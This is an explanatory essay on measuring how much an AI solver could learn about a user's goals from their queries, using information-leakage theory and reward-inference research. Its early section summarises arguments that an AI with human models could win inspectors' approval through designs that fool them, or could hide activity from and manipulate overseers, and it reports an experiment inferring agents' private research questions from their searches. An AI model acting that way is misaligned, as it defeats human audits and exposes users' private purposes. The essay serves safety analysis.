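# Defining human goals as the secret variable in information-leakage analysis

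## What a leakage calculation needs, and why a goal is harder to supply than a password

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security theory that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret by watching a system work. The systems are usually password checkers, cryptographic programs or anonymity protocols, and the secrets are usually passwords, identity numbers or locations. The result is a number, often in bits, which is useful because some leaks are unavoidable. A login screen that rejects a wrong password removes one candidate from an attacker's list, but hardly anyone would call the system insecure for that.

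The secret can also be a human purpose. Someone who watches a laboratory's questions to a search engine or an AI system may be able to work out what the laboratory is trying to achieve, so it seems natural to ask how many bits the questions gave away. The formulas work for a purpose as they do for a password, but only if it is expressed as a random variable, with a list of possible values and a probability for each. Purposes do not come in that form, so an analyst has to choose the values and probabilities, and different choices can give different figures for the same questions.

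Such a figure would be useful in AI safety. For example, developers might build an AI system, here called the *solver*, to answer technical questions in a single domain, such as membrane design, and try to leave it without any model of people. But users ask about one membrane rather than another because they want something. The developers would like to know how much the solver could learn about human goals from the queries alone.

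### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for building a solver this way in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They define a human model as any model of human preferences, thinking or behaviour inside an AI system. Their first concern is that human models make the system's work harder to check. Suppose an advanced AI designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design in a sandbox before building it. If the AI has no human model, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good. If it has one, it may have found a design suited to winning the inspectors' approval, and they have only their own judgement to catch this with. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of the material. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information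 (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem altogether. Inspectors who keep rejecting designs and debugging the system also select, over many rounds, for designs that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

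Their other reasons mostly concern what happens when something goes wrong. A programming error, such as their toy example of an objective with its sign reversed, seems more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about human preferences than in one that knows about puzzles. A good psychological model makes it easier for a system to hide its activity from overseers or manipulate them, and a system that encodes human values accurately gives outsiders something to threaten. So they would like the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences to be low as well. They also worry that detailed models of people might be able to suffer, or might contain goal-directed subsystems nobody intended, though they think the extra risk from such subsystems is small. They offer these reasons as a case for more research, not as a decisive one, and admit that it is hard to specify useful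 tasks without human models.

Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that even an abstract puzzle leaks some information about the people who set it. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a later post on a related proposal, treats some leakage as inevitable in practice, because human artefacts show which concepts come naturally to humans. Its author thinks a moderate amount might be fine but would be uneasy about relying on that. Judging whether the leakage is moderate requires an estimate of its size, and neither piece gives one.

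Recent work shows that queries can reveal what the asker wants to know. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents 1,001 chains of questions, most of which drew on both private company documents and public web sources. A second language model saw only the agents' web searches, in order, and tried to infer what the agents wanted to find out. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020, which reveals its question. A third search, on a new question, contains the figure 15%, and an observer can infer from the three searches that traffic grew by 15%. Across model families and sizes, the observer often recovered the research question, the private facts, or both. The askers were AI agents, and the observer saw every search, which Gurung and colleagues regard as a stress test. The rates therefore do not apply to a chemist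 typing questions to a solver, though the mechanism probably does.

### The quantities

The *secret*, written X, is the random variable whose value the observer is trying to learn. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) takes its possible values from a finite set. When the secret is a goal, that set is the *goal space*. The *prior* π gives each value x a probability π(x) before the observer sees anything, and these probabilities sum to 1.

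The system enters as a *channel* C, a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each possible observation y. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of observing y when the secret is x, so each row also sums to 1. Prior and channel together give the overall probability of each observation and, by Bayes' rule, the *posterior*, which is the observer's revised set of probabilities after seeing y:

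p(y) = Σₓ π(x) C(x, y)

p(x | y) = π(x) C(x, y) / p(y)

Leakage compares the observer's position before the observation with the position afterwards. The measures differ in how they score a position. Shannon entropy scores it by uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σₓ π(x) log₂ π(x)

This is roughly the number of yes/no questions that the observer would need on average, choosing them well, to pin the value down. Each observation leaves its own posterior with its own entropy, and the conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average of those entropies, weighted by p(y):

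H(X | Y) = Σ_y p(y) H(X | Y = y)

*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, built their measure of leakage in programs from these quantities. One of their examples can also be read as showing a weakness in entropy. An attacker knows from studies of other organisations that one user in eight picks a password from a set of 256 dictionary words, and that the rest choose evenly among all the other eight-character strings. The entropy of this prior is about 50.5 bits, but the attacker's best single guess, any one of the dictionary words, is right with probability 1/2,048. If all passwords were equally likely and the entropy were the same, the chance would be about one in 1.6 quadrillion.

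Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed scoring the observer's position by that single guess instead. *Bayes vulnerability* is the probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before the observation it is the largest probability in the prior, and afterwards it is the average over what the observer might see:

V(π) = maxₓ π(x)

V(π, C) = Σ_y maxₓ π(x) C(x, y)

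*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises this probability:

L(π, C) = log₂ [ V(π, C) / V(π) ]

One bit of leakage means that the observation doubles the chance of a correct guess, and two bits means that it quadruples the chance. Smith argued in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (2011) that mutual information and entropy do not give very satisfactory security guarantees, and much of the field has moved to measures based on guessing. Kumar and Garrabrant still use mutual information, so both kinds of measure are worth knowing.

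### Eight purposes and two interfaces

Suppose a laboratory asks a solver to design a filtration membrane. The laboratory has one of eight purposes, defined by three either/or choices. The membrane is for health or industry, the results will be public or commercial, and the laboratory wants a pilot batch or mass production. The observer thinks all eight purposes are equally likely, so π(x) = 1/8 for each.

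The laboratory's questions can go through either of two interfaces. Interface A reveals only the sector, and Interface B reveals only the other two features.

| Purpose | Sector | Results | Scale | Observation through A | Observation through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | health | public | pilot | health | public, pilot |
| 2 | health | public | mass | health | public, mass |
| 3 | health | commercial | pilot | health | commercial, pilot |
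| 4 | health | commercial | mass | health | commercial, mass |
| 5 | industry | public | pilot | industry | public, pilot |
| 6 | industry | public | mass | industry | public, mass |
| 7 | industry | commercial | pilot | industry | commercial, pilot |
| 8 | industry | commercial | mass | industry | commercial, mass |

The channel for interface A has two columns, "health" and "industry". The rows for purposes 1 to 4 have a 1 under "health" and a 0 under "industry", and the rows for purposes 5 to 8 have the reverse. Each observation therefore has probability 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. An observer who sees "health" gives purposes 1 to 4 a posterior probability of 1/4 each and rules out the others.

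The entropy before the observation is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Whichever sector the observer sees, four equally likely purposes remain, so the conditional entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

For the guessing measure, the observer has a 1/8 chance of naming the purpose before seeing anything. The largest value of π(x) C(x, y) in each of the two columns is 1/8, so the chance afterwards is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The observation doubles that chance, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

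The two measures agree here because interface A cuts the list exactly in half, but they can differ. Clark and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows that a user called John has chosen one of eight equally likely colour words as a password, and who gets one attempt at logging in. This secret has 3 bits of entropy, like the laboratory's purpose. The attempt succeeds with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves seven candidates, so the mutual information is only about 0.54 bits. The attacker's chance of naming the password afterwards is 1/8 from the case where the attempt succeeds, plus 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8 from the case where it fails. The total is 1/4, double the chance before the attempt, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, the same as for interface A. The leakage figure therefore depends on the analyst's choice of measure, even for a password. For a goal, the analyst must also choose which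 purposes to group together, and whether interface A or interface B leaks more will turn out to depend on that choice.

### What a password brings with it

*Modeling secrets* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) opens with the question of what a secret is, and gives passwords, social security numbers and current locations as undisputed examples. A post titled *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* defines a secret-keeping AI as one whose actions have no mutual information with some chosen feature of the world. The definition starts with a function that assigns one option from a set to every possible state of the world. A computer password, the post's own example, is an easy case because anyone can write that function down, whereas most of the work in analyzing a goal is writing the function.

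A password has five things that a goal may lack: an agreed set of possible values, exactly one true value, a value fixed before the observation, a source of probabilities, and a known process by which the value affects the observation. The following sections discuss these in order.

Anyone who knows the rules for a password can list its possible values. The passwords in Clark and colleagues' example have eight ASCII characters, which gives 2⁵⁶ possibilities, and two analysts working separately will get the same number. Recent experiments on language models use secrets of this kind. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) uses a single word, which a model must not reveal while it writes a short story. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses a number of known length, which eight commercial models were told to protect.

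Researchers who study intent have no such common list. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes SNOOP, a tool that uses the web activity of a user's AI agent to infer what the user wanted. It sorts intents into six kinds: identify, explain, compare, assess, recommend and quantify. Gurung and colleagues use no categories. Their observer lists the research questions that the agent seems to be pursuing, and a judge model scores the list from 1 to 5 against the true question. The choice affects the calculation, because with six equally likely categories, no observation can leak more than log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, by either measure. All 2.6 bits could leak, making the observer certain that the laboratory wants to *compare* two membranes, without revealing whether the membranes are for hospitals or refineries.

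A prior assumes that exactly one of the values is true, so its probabilities sum to 1. That assumption holds for John's password, because he has only one for his account. But a laboratory may want its membrane for dialysis and also hope to sell it to refineries. Two rows of the table are then true at once, and the formulas don't cover that case. SNOOP partly addresses the problem by assigning a primary intent and, where the evidence supports it, a secondary one. That is a sensible way to describe a user, but a pair of intents is not one of the six values.

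A channel also runs in one direction. C(x, y) is the probability of y given x, so x must be set before y is observed. John chose his password before the attacker sat down, and the experimenters in *Can You Keep a Secret?* supplied the word before the story began. But people often find out what they want by asking. A chemist may put a general question to the solver, read the answer, and only then see a commercial use for the material. Gurung and colleagues compare their chained tasks to a conversation in which the user asks a new question after each answer. Their benchmark fixes the whole chain in advance, which makes scoring possible, but a real user might not have thought of the third question when typing the first.

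The next difficulty is assigning probabilities to the possible secrets. Alvim and colleagues say that a prior can describe either the procedure that picks the secret or what the observer knows about the population that the secret's owner comes from. For a password, either kind of prior can be well grounded. Clark and colleagues consider three sources for a prior on John's password, namely a tip from an insider, studies of users elsewhere, and a company policy of generating passwords at random. The same single login attempt then leaks about 0.54 bits, about 0.006 bits, or less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits, respectively. Whose prior the analyst should use is debatable, but each of these has a basis that one could check.

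No known random procedure generates a laboratory's purpose, and there is no census of purposes. A reply in the discussion under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises a harder version of the problem. Mutual information needs a random variable, and if the secret is what humans are like in general, nobody can repeat an AI's whole training in worlds where humans are different. One laboratory's purpose is a less difficult case because there are many laboratories with different purposes. An analyst could in principle count how often each purpose occurs, once somebody had decided what counts as a purpose.

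The last input is the channel. The theory usually assumes that the observer knows the whole table, which is reasonable for a login program because its code determines the table. When no code does, experimenters can still estimate the table if they control the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the secret word never appeared in any story but still affected what the models wrote. One model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. That row of the table would have been hard to predict, but the experimenters could assign words, collect stories and measure how often the stories revealed the word. They found no leakage in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and leakage of 83–84% in two families of models with 12 billion or more.

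A goal reaches the solver through a person who decides what to ask, so the analyst needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people with a given goal choose their questions. The table for interface A contains only zeros and ones because the example assumes that every health laboratory's questions look like health questions. Suppose instead that one laboratory in ten, in either sector, happens to word its questions so that they look as if they came from the other sector. This change alone lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to about 0.53 and the min-entropy leakage from 1 bit to about 0.85, with the interface, the eight purposes and the prior unchanged.

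## Ways to write a human goal as the value of a variable

The simplest way to turn a goal into a variable is to list the possible goals, as with the eight purposes of the membrane laboratory. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and psychology have written goals as reward functions, small computer programs and plain sentences. The secret can also be a person's later conduct instead of their purpose. Each choice gives X a different set of possible values, and each requires a behavioural model to define the channel.

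### An item on a list of end states

Plan-recognition programs try to infer an agent's goal from its actions, usually starting from a fixed list of possible goals. Each goal is an end state, a set of facts that the agent wants to make true. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, tested such a method on four lists. In one task the agent walks through a maze of locked doors to fetch one of three coloured gems, and in another it stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The longest list has 20 goals, each a different set of attacks on up to ten computer servers. Tan and colleagues gave every goal on a list the same probability, which limits the leakage to about 1.6 bits for the gems and 4.3 bits for the attacks.

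X can be an item from a list of end states, such as "a hospital is using the membrane for dialysis" or "a refinery has installed it". This suits goals with a clear finish. The leakage formulas need no changes, and anyone who later learns the laboratory's goal can check whether the observer guessed correctly. But an end state doesn't show how much the laboratory wants to reach it or what it would accept instead. If two laboratories both want a dialysis membrane, but one would drop the project if a unit cost more than €5 and the other would pay €50, they will probably ask different questions about materials even though X has the same value for both.

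Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their lists are finite, although they think the space of human goals is "easily infinite", and that they treat every goal as final, although people often pursue one goal as a step towards another.

### A reward function

A reward function gives a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Economists usually call it a utility function. The attempt to infer it from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function can express the difference between the two laboratories above. Both might give 10 to a dialysis membrane that costs €5, but for a membrane that costs €50, one might give 0 and the other 9.

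Rewards are real numbers, so an analyst who wants a finite set of possible goals has to round them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does this in a set of small simulated tasks. The reward consists of three numbers, each at one of four levels, which gives 4³ = 64 reward functions and 6 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. Eight levels would give 512 functions and 9 bits, even if the simulated people behaved exactly as before.

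A more serious problem is that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which action is best. *Potential shaping* is a less obvious case. Give each stage s of a project a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero once the project is over. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from stage s to stage s′ by action a, the shaped reward is

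R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the person's discount for each further step into the future. When the person leaves a stage, the shaping takes away whatever it added when they entered.

Suppose the membrane project has three stages: no prototype, an untested prototype, and a tested membrane, which ends the project. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for the untested prototype and 0 for the other stages.

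| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build a prototype | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Test the prototype | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Leave the prototype untested for one period | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Scrap the prototype | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

These columns look like different purposes. A laboratory with the original rewards wants a tested membrane. A laboratory with the shaped rewards seems to want a prototype for its own sake and to dislike leaving it untested. But both will build a prototype and test it immediately. Under either column, counting future rewards, testing immediately yields 1 more than waiting a period and 1.9 more than scrapping the prototype. So even a laboratory that sometimes made mistakes, and made a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, would make the same mistakes equally often in both cases.

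*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity each kind of data leaves. It puts two reward functions in the same class if and only if they would produce the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If the data come from someone who always takes a best action, for example, a function shares its class with all its positive multiples and all its shaped versions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, under a standard model of noisy choice, shaping is the only ambiguity left, but it remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite problems to ones with continuous states and actions.

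No number of queries can therefore separate two functions in the same class, so it makes sense to treat the class as the secret. This leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the queries depend on the function only through its class, but it lowers the secret's total entropy. Suppose that eight equally likely functions fall into two classes of four, and that an observer learns 1 bit by identifying the class. If the function is the secret, 2 of its 3 bits are still hidden, and an analyst could report that the interface protects most of the laboratory's goal. It is fairer to treat the class as the secret and report that nothing is hidden, since the 2 remaining bits make no difference to anything the laboratory does.

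That holds only while circumstances stay the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, explain that reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose the second laboratory gets its reward of 9 for commissioning a prototype, whether or not one arrives. As long as prototypes always arrive, it behaves like the first. If the workshop closes, the second laboratory will keep commissioning prototypes, while the first has no reason to. Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. An analyst should therefore form the classes from all the situations in which the solver will receive queries.

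### A program that scores what happens

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games into short programs. Each program specifies what counts as playing, such as throwing a ball into a bin, and how to score it. An interpreter runs the program on a record of what a player did and returns the score. The researchers also kept 382 records of participants moving around the room and could run the programs on them.

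The laboratory's goal might become a program that requires a pilot batch to pass a blood-compatibility test, then requires the cost to stay under €5 a unit until the laboratory has made 10,000 units, and uses the number of units delivered to clinics as the score. A program can express order and conditions ("then", "until") that an end state leaves out, and people can read it more easily than a table of rewards. It can also combine familiar parts into goals that nobody has listed. In the bedroom games, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. If people vary this much when they invent games in one room, a list of goals compiled from some laboratories will probably miss another laboratory's goal.

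To test whether programs capture human goals, Davidson and colleagues built a model that writes new programs and asked 100 people to rate the games. Ratings did not differ significantly between human games and generated games of a similar type, but people rated generated games unlike any in the human set as less human-like. This is good evidence that the language can express playful goals in a bedroom, but weaker evidence that it can express research goals, which may depend on money, rivals and regulators.

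The set of programs is infinite, so the analyst has to limit their length or choose a prior that makes long ones improbable. Two programs can also give the same score to every possible record, which brings back the problem of equivalent functions. Translating goals into programs is also difficult. Davidson and colleagues did it by hand and acknowledge that the translation may have been arbitrary. They left out six games as unclear or under-specified and two as too complex. They see no obvious way to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that such a goal might correspond to a probability distribution over several programs. A laboratory that wants its membrane "to help people" would pose the same problem.

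### A sentence in ordinary language

The laboratory might write its goal as a sentence, such as "We want a cheap dialysis membrane for rural clinics." A sentence can express abstract goals as easily as concrete ones, and people normally answer in sentences when asked what they want. Participants in Davidson and colleagues' study described their games in sentences before anyone translated them, and in *MosaicLeaks* the observer's guesses about what an AI agent wanted to know were also sentences.

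Sentences, however, are awkward as a set of values. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, or about 133 bits, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Many of the others are paraphrases of one another. Suppose that each of the laboratory's eight purposes has four equally common wordings. The 32 sentences have 5 bits of entropy, but an observer who becomes certain of the purpose has learned only 3 bits, because the other 2 concern the choice of words. An interface that revealed only whether the laboratory writes "cheap" or "low-cost" would leak information about the sentence and perhaps none about the goal, so the analyst has to group sentences by meaning before calculating anything.

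Davidson and colleagues mention that listeners may also form different ideas of what the same sentence means. "Cheap" could mean €5 to a clinic and €50 to a hospital supplier, and those two customers might ask the solver quite different questions.

### What the person does later

Instead of a purpose, an analyst can let X be an outcome that people can eventually observe. For the laboratory, the values might be "sold the membrane to a hospital within two years", "sold it to a refinery", "published the design" and "did none of these", with a rule for cases where more than one is true. This variable has a finite set of values, and the analyst can estimate its probabilities by counting how many past laboratories had each outcome. If the analyst also has records of those laboratories' queries, they can estimate the channel.

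Rawat and Rust describe a similar choice in economics. *Reduced-form* models summarise what people do without inferring their preferences, so they need not assume that people are rational. But they are weaker at predicting what people will do when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied too little for economists to predict the effect of a cut from past data with much confidence. They instead estimated car buyers' preferences and simulated the new tax. Similarly, an analyst who has only counted what laboratories did under existing rules on medical devices would have little basis for saying what their queries reveal after the rules change.

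Conduct also differs from purpose because plans fail. Suppose that four in five laboratories end up selling to their intended sector and the rest switch. Interface A, from the earlier example, reveals the intended sector exactly, which is 1 bit, but it gives only about 0.28 bits about the sector in which the laboratory eventually sells. Both figures are correct because they measure information about different secrets. Tan and colleagues warn against taking failure to reach a goal as evidence that people never wanted it, and an analysis of conduct cannot distinguish between the two.

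The solver's answers may also have affected what the laboratory did, because it read them before selling its membrane. If the solver reports that no affordable material is safe in contact with blood, a laboratory with medical plans may sell to refineries instead. The mutual information between queries and conduct is still well defined, but some of it may come from the solver's influence on the laboratory, which people don't usually call a leak.

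### From goals to questions

The analyst may be able to estimate a channel for later conduct by counting. The other four kinds of variable generally need a behavioural model, and the usual one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*. If u(x, y) is the usefulness of question y to a person with goal x, the probability that the person asks it is

C(x, y) = exp(β u(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(β u(x, y′))

The *rationality parameter* β is zero or more. At β = 0 the person chooses questions at random, and as β grows, the person picks the most useful question more reliably. Chan and colleagues describe this as the most popular model of noisy choice in research on inferring rewards. Economists use the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that people always choose what is best for them and that the choices look random because the observer cannot see all of their reasons.

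Suppose a laboratory has one of two equally likely goals, health or industry. It sends either a question about blood, which fits health, or a question about solvents, which fits industry. The question that fits its goal has usefulness 1 and the other has usefulness 0. At β = 1, the laboratory sends the fitting question with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. An observer who sees the question about blood therefore thinks health is about 73% likely. The observer's uncertainty about the goal falls from 1 bit to about 0.84 bits, so the question reveals about 0.16 bits.

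| β | Probability of the fitting question | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| very large | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The goals, the prior and the interface are the same in every row, but an analyst who assumes β = 4 will report more than five times as much mutual information as one who assumes β = 1.

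A more rational person can reveal less about their goal. If we add a general question about pore size, with a usefulness of 2 for both goals, the mutual information becomes about 0.05 bits at β = 1, 0.06 at β = 2 and 0.02 at β = 4. It approaches zero as β grows, because both kinds of laboratory then ask about pore size almost every time. Chan and colleagues proved that in some simple problems, a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person reveal it completely. They found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic with one of four reward functions. A driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A short-sighted driver behaved in two distinct ways depending on the reward, so the observer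 learned about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify it.

Nobody knows the right β for a laboratory. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier researchers have fitted different values to different kinds of feedback and different annotators, or one value to everybody. β is also hard to separate from the strength of the person's preferences, because the formula contains only the product of β and u. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that if β is known, doubling every reward makes the person's choices more consistent. If β is unknown, the doubling can't be detected, because someone who cares twice as much but chooses half as carefully behaves the same way.

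The form of the rule matters as well as its parameter. In one of Tan and colleagues' mazes, the agent picks up a key that suggests it wants the yellow gem, then turns back for another key that it needs for the blue one. An observer using the Boltzmann rule still favoured yellow, because under that rule an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps by accident. An observer that modelled the agent as planning a few steps at a time switched to blue, as did the eight people who judged the same movements. Across ten such cases, the planning model's estimates correlated with the human judgements at 0.89, and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. Eight judges is a small sample, but the example shows how much two observers with the same list of goals and the same prior can disagree about the same actions.

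In Chan and colleagues' simulations, observers who treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour and kept their prior. Mutual information is an upper limit on what an observer can learn on average, and an observer reaches it only with the right model of the person. A solver with no model of people may well learn less than the calculated mutual information.

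### Telling preferences from mistakes

The Boltzmann rule assumes that mistakes are random and that worse ones are rarer, but real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who allows only for random error cannot conclude this, and might infer that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines.

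Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn a person's mistakes and preferences together from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases, so the behaviour is π = p(R). They suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Any reward function still fits π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless.

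It seems natural to reply that the observer should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible:

- The laboratory wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
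- The laboratory wants to do exactly what it does at each moment.
- The laboratory wants to avoid everything it does, and always chooses what it likes least.

A short piece of code can produce any of these explanations from a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation, such as that a laboratory wants a dialysis membrane and underestimates how long tests take, also has to specify the biases and their strength. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make the code longer, but they support that claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. They have stronger support for a second result, that every believable explanation has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the preferences and the planner. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*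 (2022) uses entropy to describe the underlying problem, which is that the reward and the planner together contain strictly more information than the behaviour.

The argument matters for leakage because each row of the channel is an average over planners:

C(x, y) = Σ_p P(p) P(y | x, p)

This sum has no definite value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann note about the equivalent sum for rewards. In the laboratory example with two goals and two questions, some laboratories might consistently ask the question that fits the other goal. If none do, the mutual information is 1 bit. If one in ten do, it is about 0.53 bits, and if half do, it is zero. In every case, half of the laboratories ask about blood and half about solvents, and each sticks to its subject however many questions it sends. The query logs would look the same in all three cases,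 so no amount of logging could show which figure is right.

Almost anyone would reject the idea that half of all laboratories ask the opposite of what they need, but they would do so from general knowledge about people, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. They call such assumptions about people normative. They think people must share some of them to judge each other's motives as consistently as they do, and they hope a small set will be enough.

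Shah and colleagues start from the modest assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone still allows reversed preferences, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks and can learn the person's biases from those. Either addition avoids the reversal. In their simulations, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used to imitate planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

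Other results are encouraging but also depend on the model. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one who assumed random noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want, as many users of a solver probably are. It proves guarantees in some cases and shows that none are possible in others. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who only watches can never distinguish certain biased users from unbiased ones, but that interventions can reveal some biases, including confirmation bias. A solver that only answers questions would not normally intervene in this way.

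For leakage, the most useful of these assumptions is probably that the goal is known in some cases. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could infer the servers' beliefs about their chances because they could safely assume that the servers wanted to win. An analyst could similarly assign goals to volunteers, or ask cooperative laboratories to state theirs, and record the questions they ask. This is easier than working out everything a person values, and it would at least rule out the reversed explanations. However, Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has direct access to a person's true reward function, so even a set of stated rewards depends on assumptions about how people report them. Assigning goals from a list avoids that problem, but volunteers may ask different questions from people who chose the goal themselves.

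The table compares the five kinds of variable. The middle column assumes that the analyst has already settled on a behavioural model.

| Value of the variable | Is the set of values finite? | Can behaviour single out the value? | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state on a list | Yes | Yes, unless two goals lead to the same questions | Yes, if experimenters assign goals; less surely if people state their own |
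| Reward function | No, unless the analyst rounds the rewards | Only up to a class of equivalent functions | Hardly, because nobody can observe a reward function directly |
| Program | No, unless the analyst limits its length | Only up to programs that score all relevant behaviour alike | Partly: a computer can score recorded behaviour, but someone has to translate the goal |
| Sentence | Only with a limit on length | At best up to sentences with the same meaning | Partly: people can state their goal, but a judge has to decide whether a guess matches it |
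| Later conduct | Yes, once the analyst sets categories and a deadline | Queries may only suggest it, but later events show it | Yes, by counting what people did |

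## Goals that are vague, nested or changing

The leakage formulas require X to have a single value, fixed before the first query, but a laboratory's goal may not meet that requirement. The laboratory may not have decided what its membrane is for, or it may want the membrane for a filter and the filter for a contract. It may want something else next month, and several people with different goals may be using the same account.

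### Is there a fact to leak?

One objection is that an undecided laboratory has no secret at all:

1. A leak reveals a fact that already held before the observation.
2. People form some of their purposes only while they are asking questions.
3. For those purposes, therefore, there was no earlier fact for the questions to leak.

The first premise is about the word "leak". Mutual information is defined for any two variables with a joint distribution, whichever comes first in time. Monday's clouds carry information about Tuesday's rain, but nobody would say that they leak it. Similarly, an analyst can calculate a figure for a purpose that the laboratory forms later, but the objection is to calling that figure leakage.

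Much research supports the second premise, though some of it shows less than it seems to. Psychologists have argued for decades that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a classic finding that people who choose A over B may still rate B higher on a numerical scale. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Such results show that answers depend on how someone asks, but not that people had no preference beforehand. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* separates three cases. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. Someone else's answers may follow the wording or the order of the options. A third person may have no underlying preference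 at all, and only this case clearly supports the premise.

Classical models of judgement assume that a person's attitudes are determined at any time, as *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) explains. Some researchers instead use mathematics from quantum mechanics, which lets an attitude be undetermined, to explain why the order of two questions can change the answers. An order effect does not prove that the attitude was undetermined, however, since the first question may remind people of something they already cared about.

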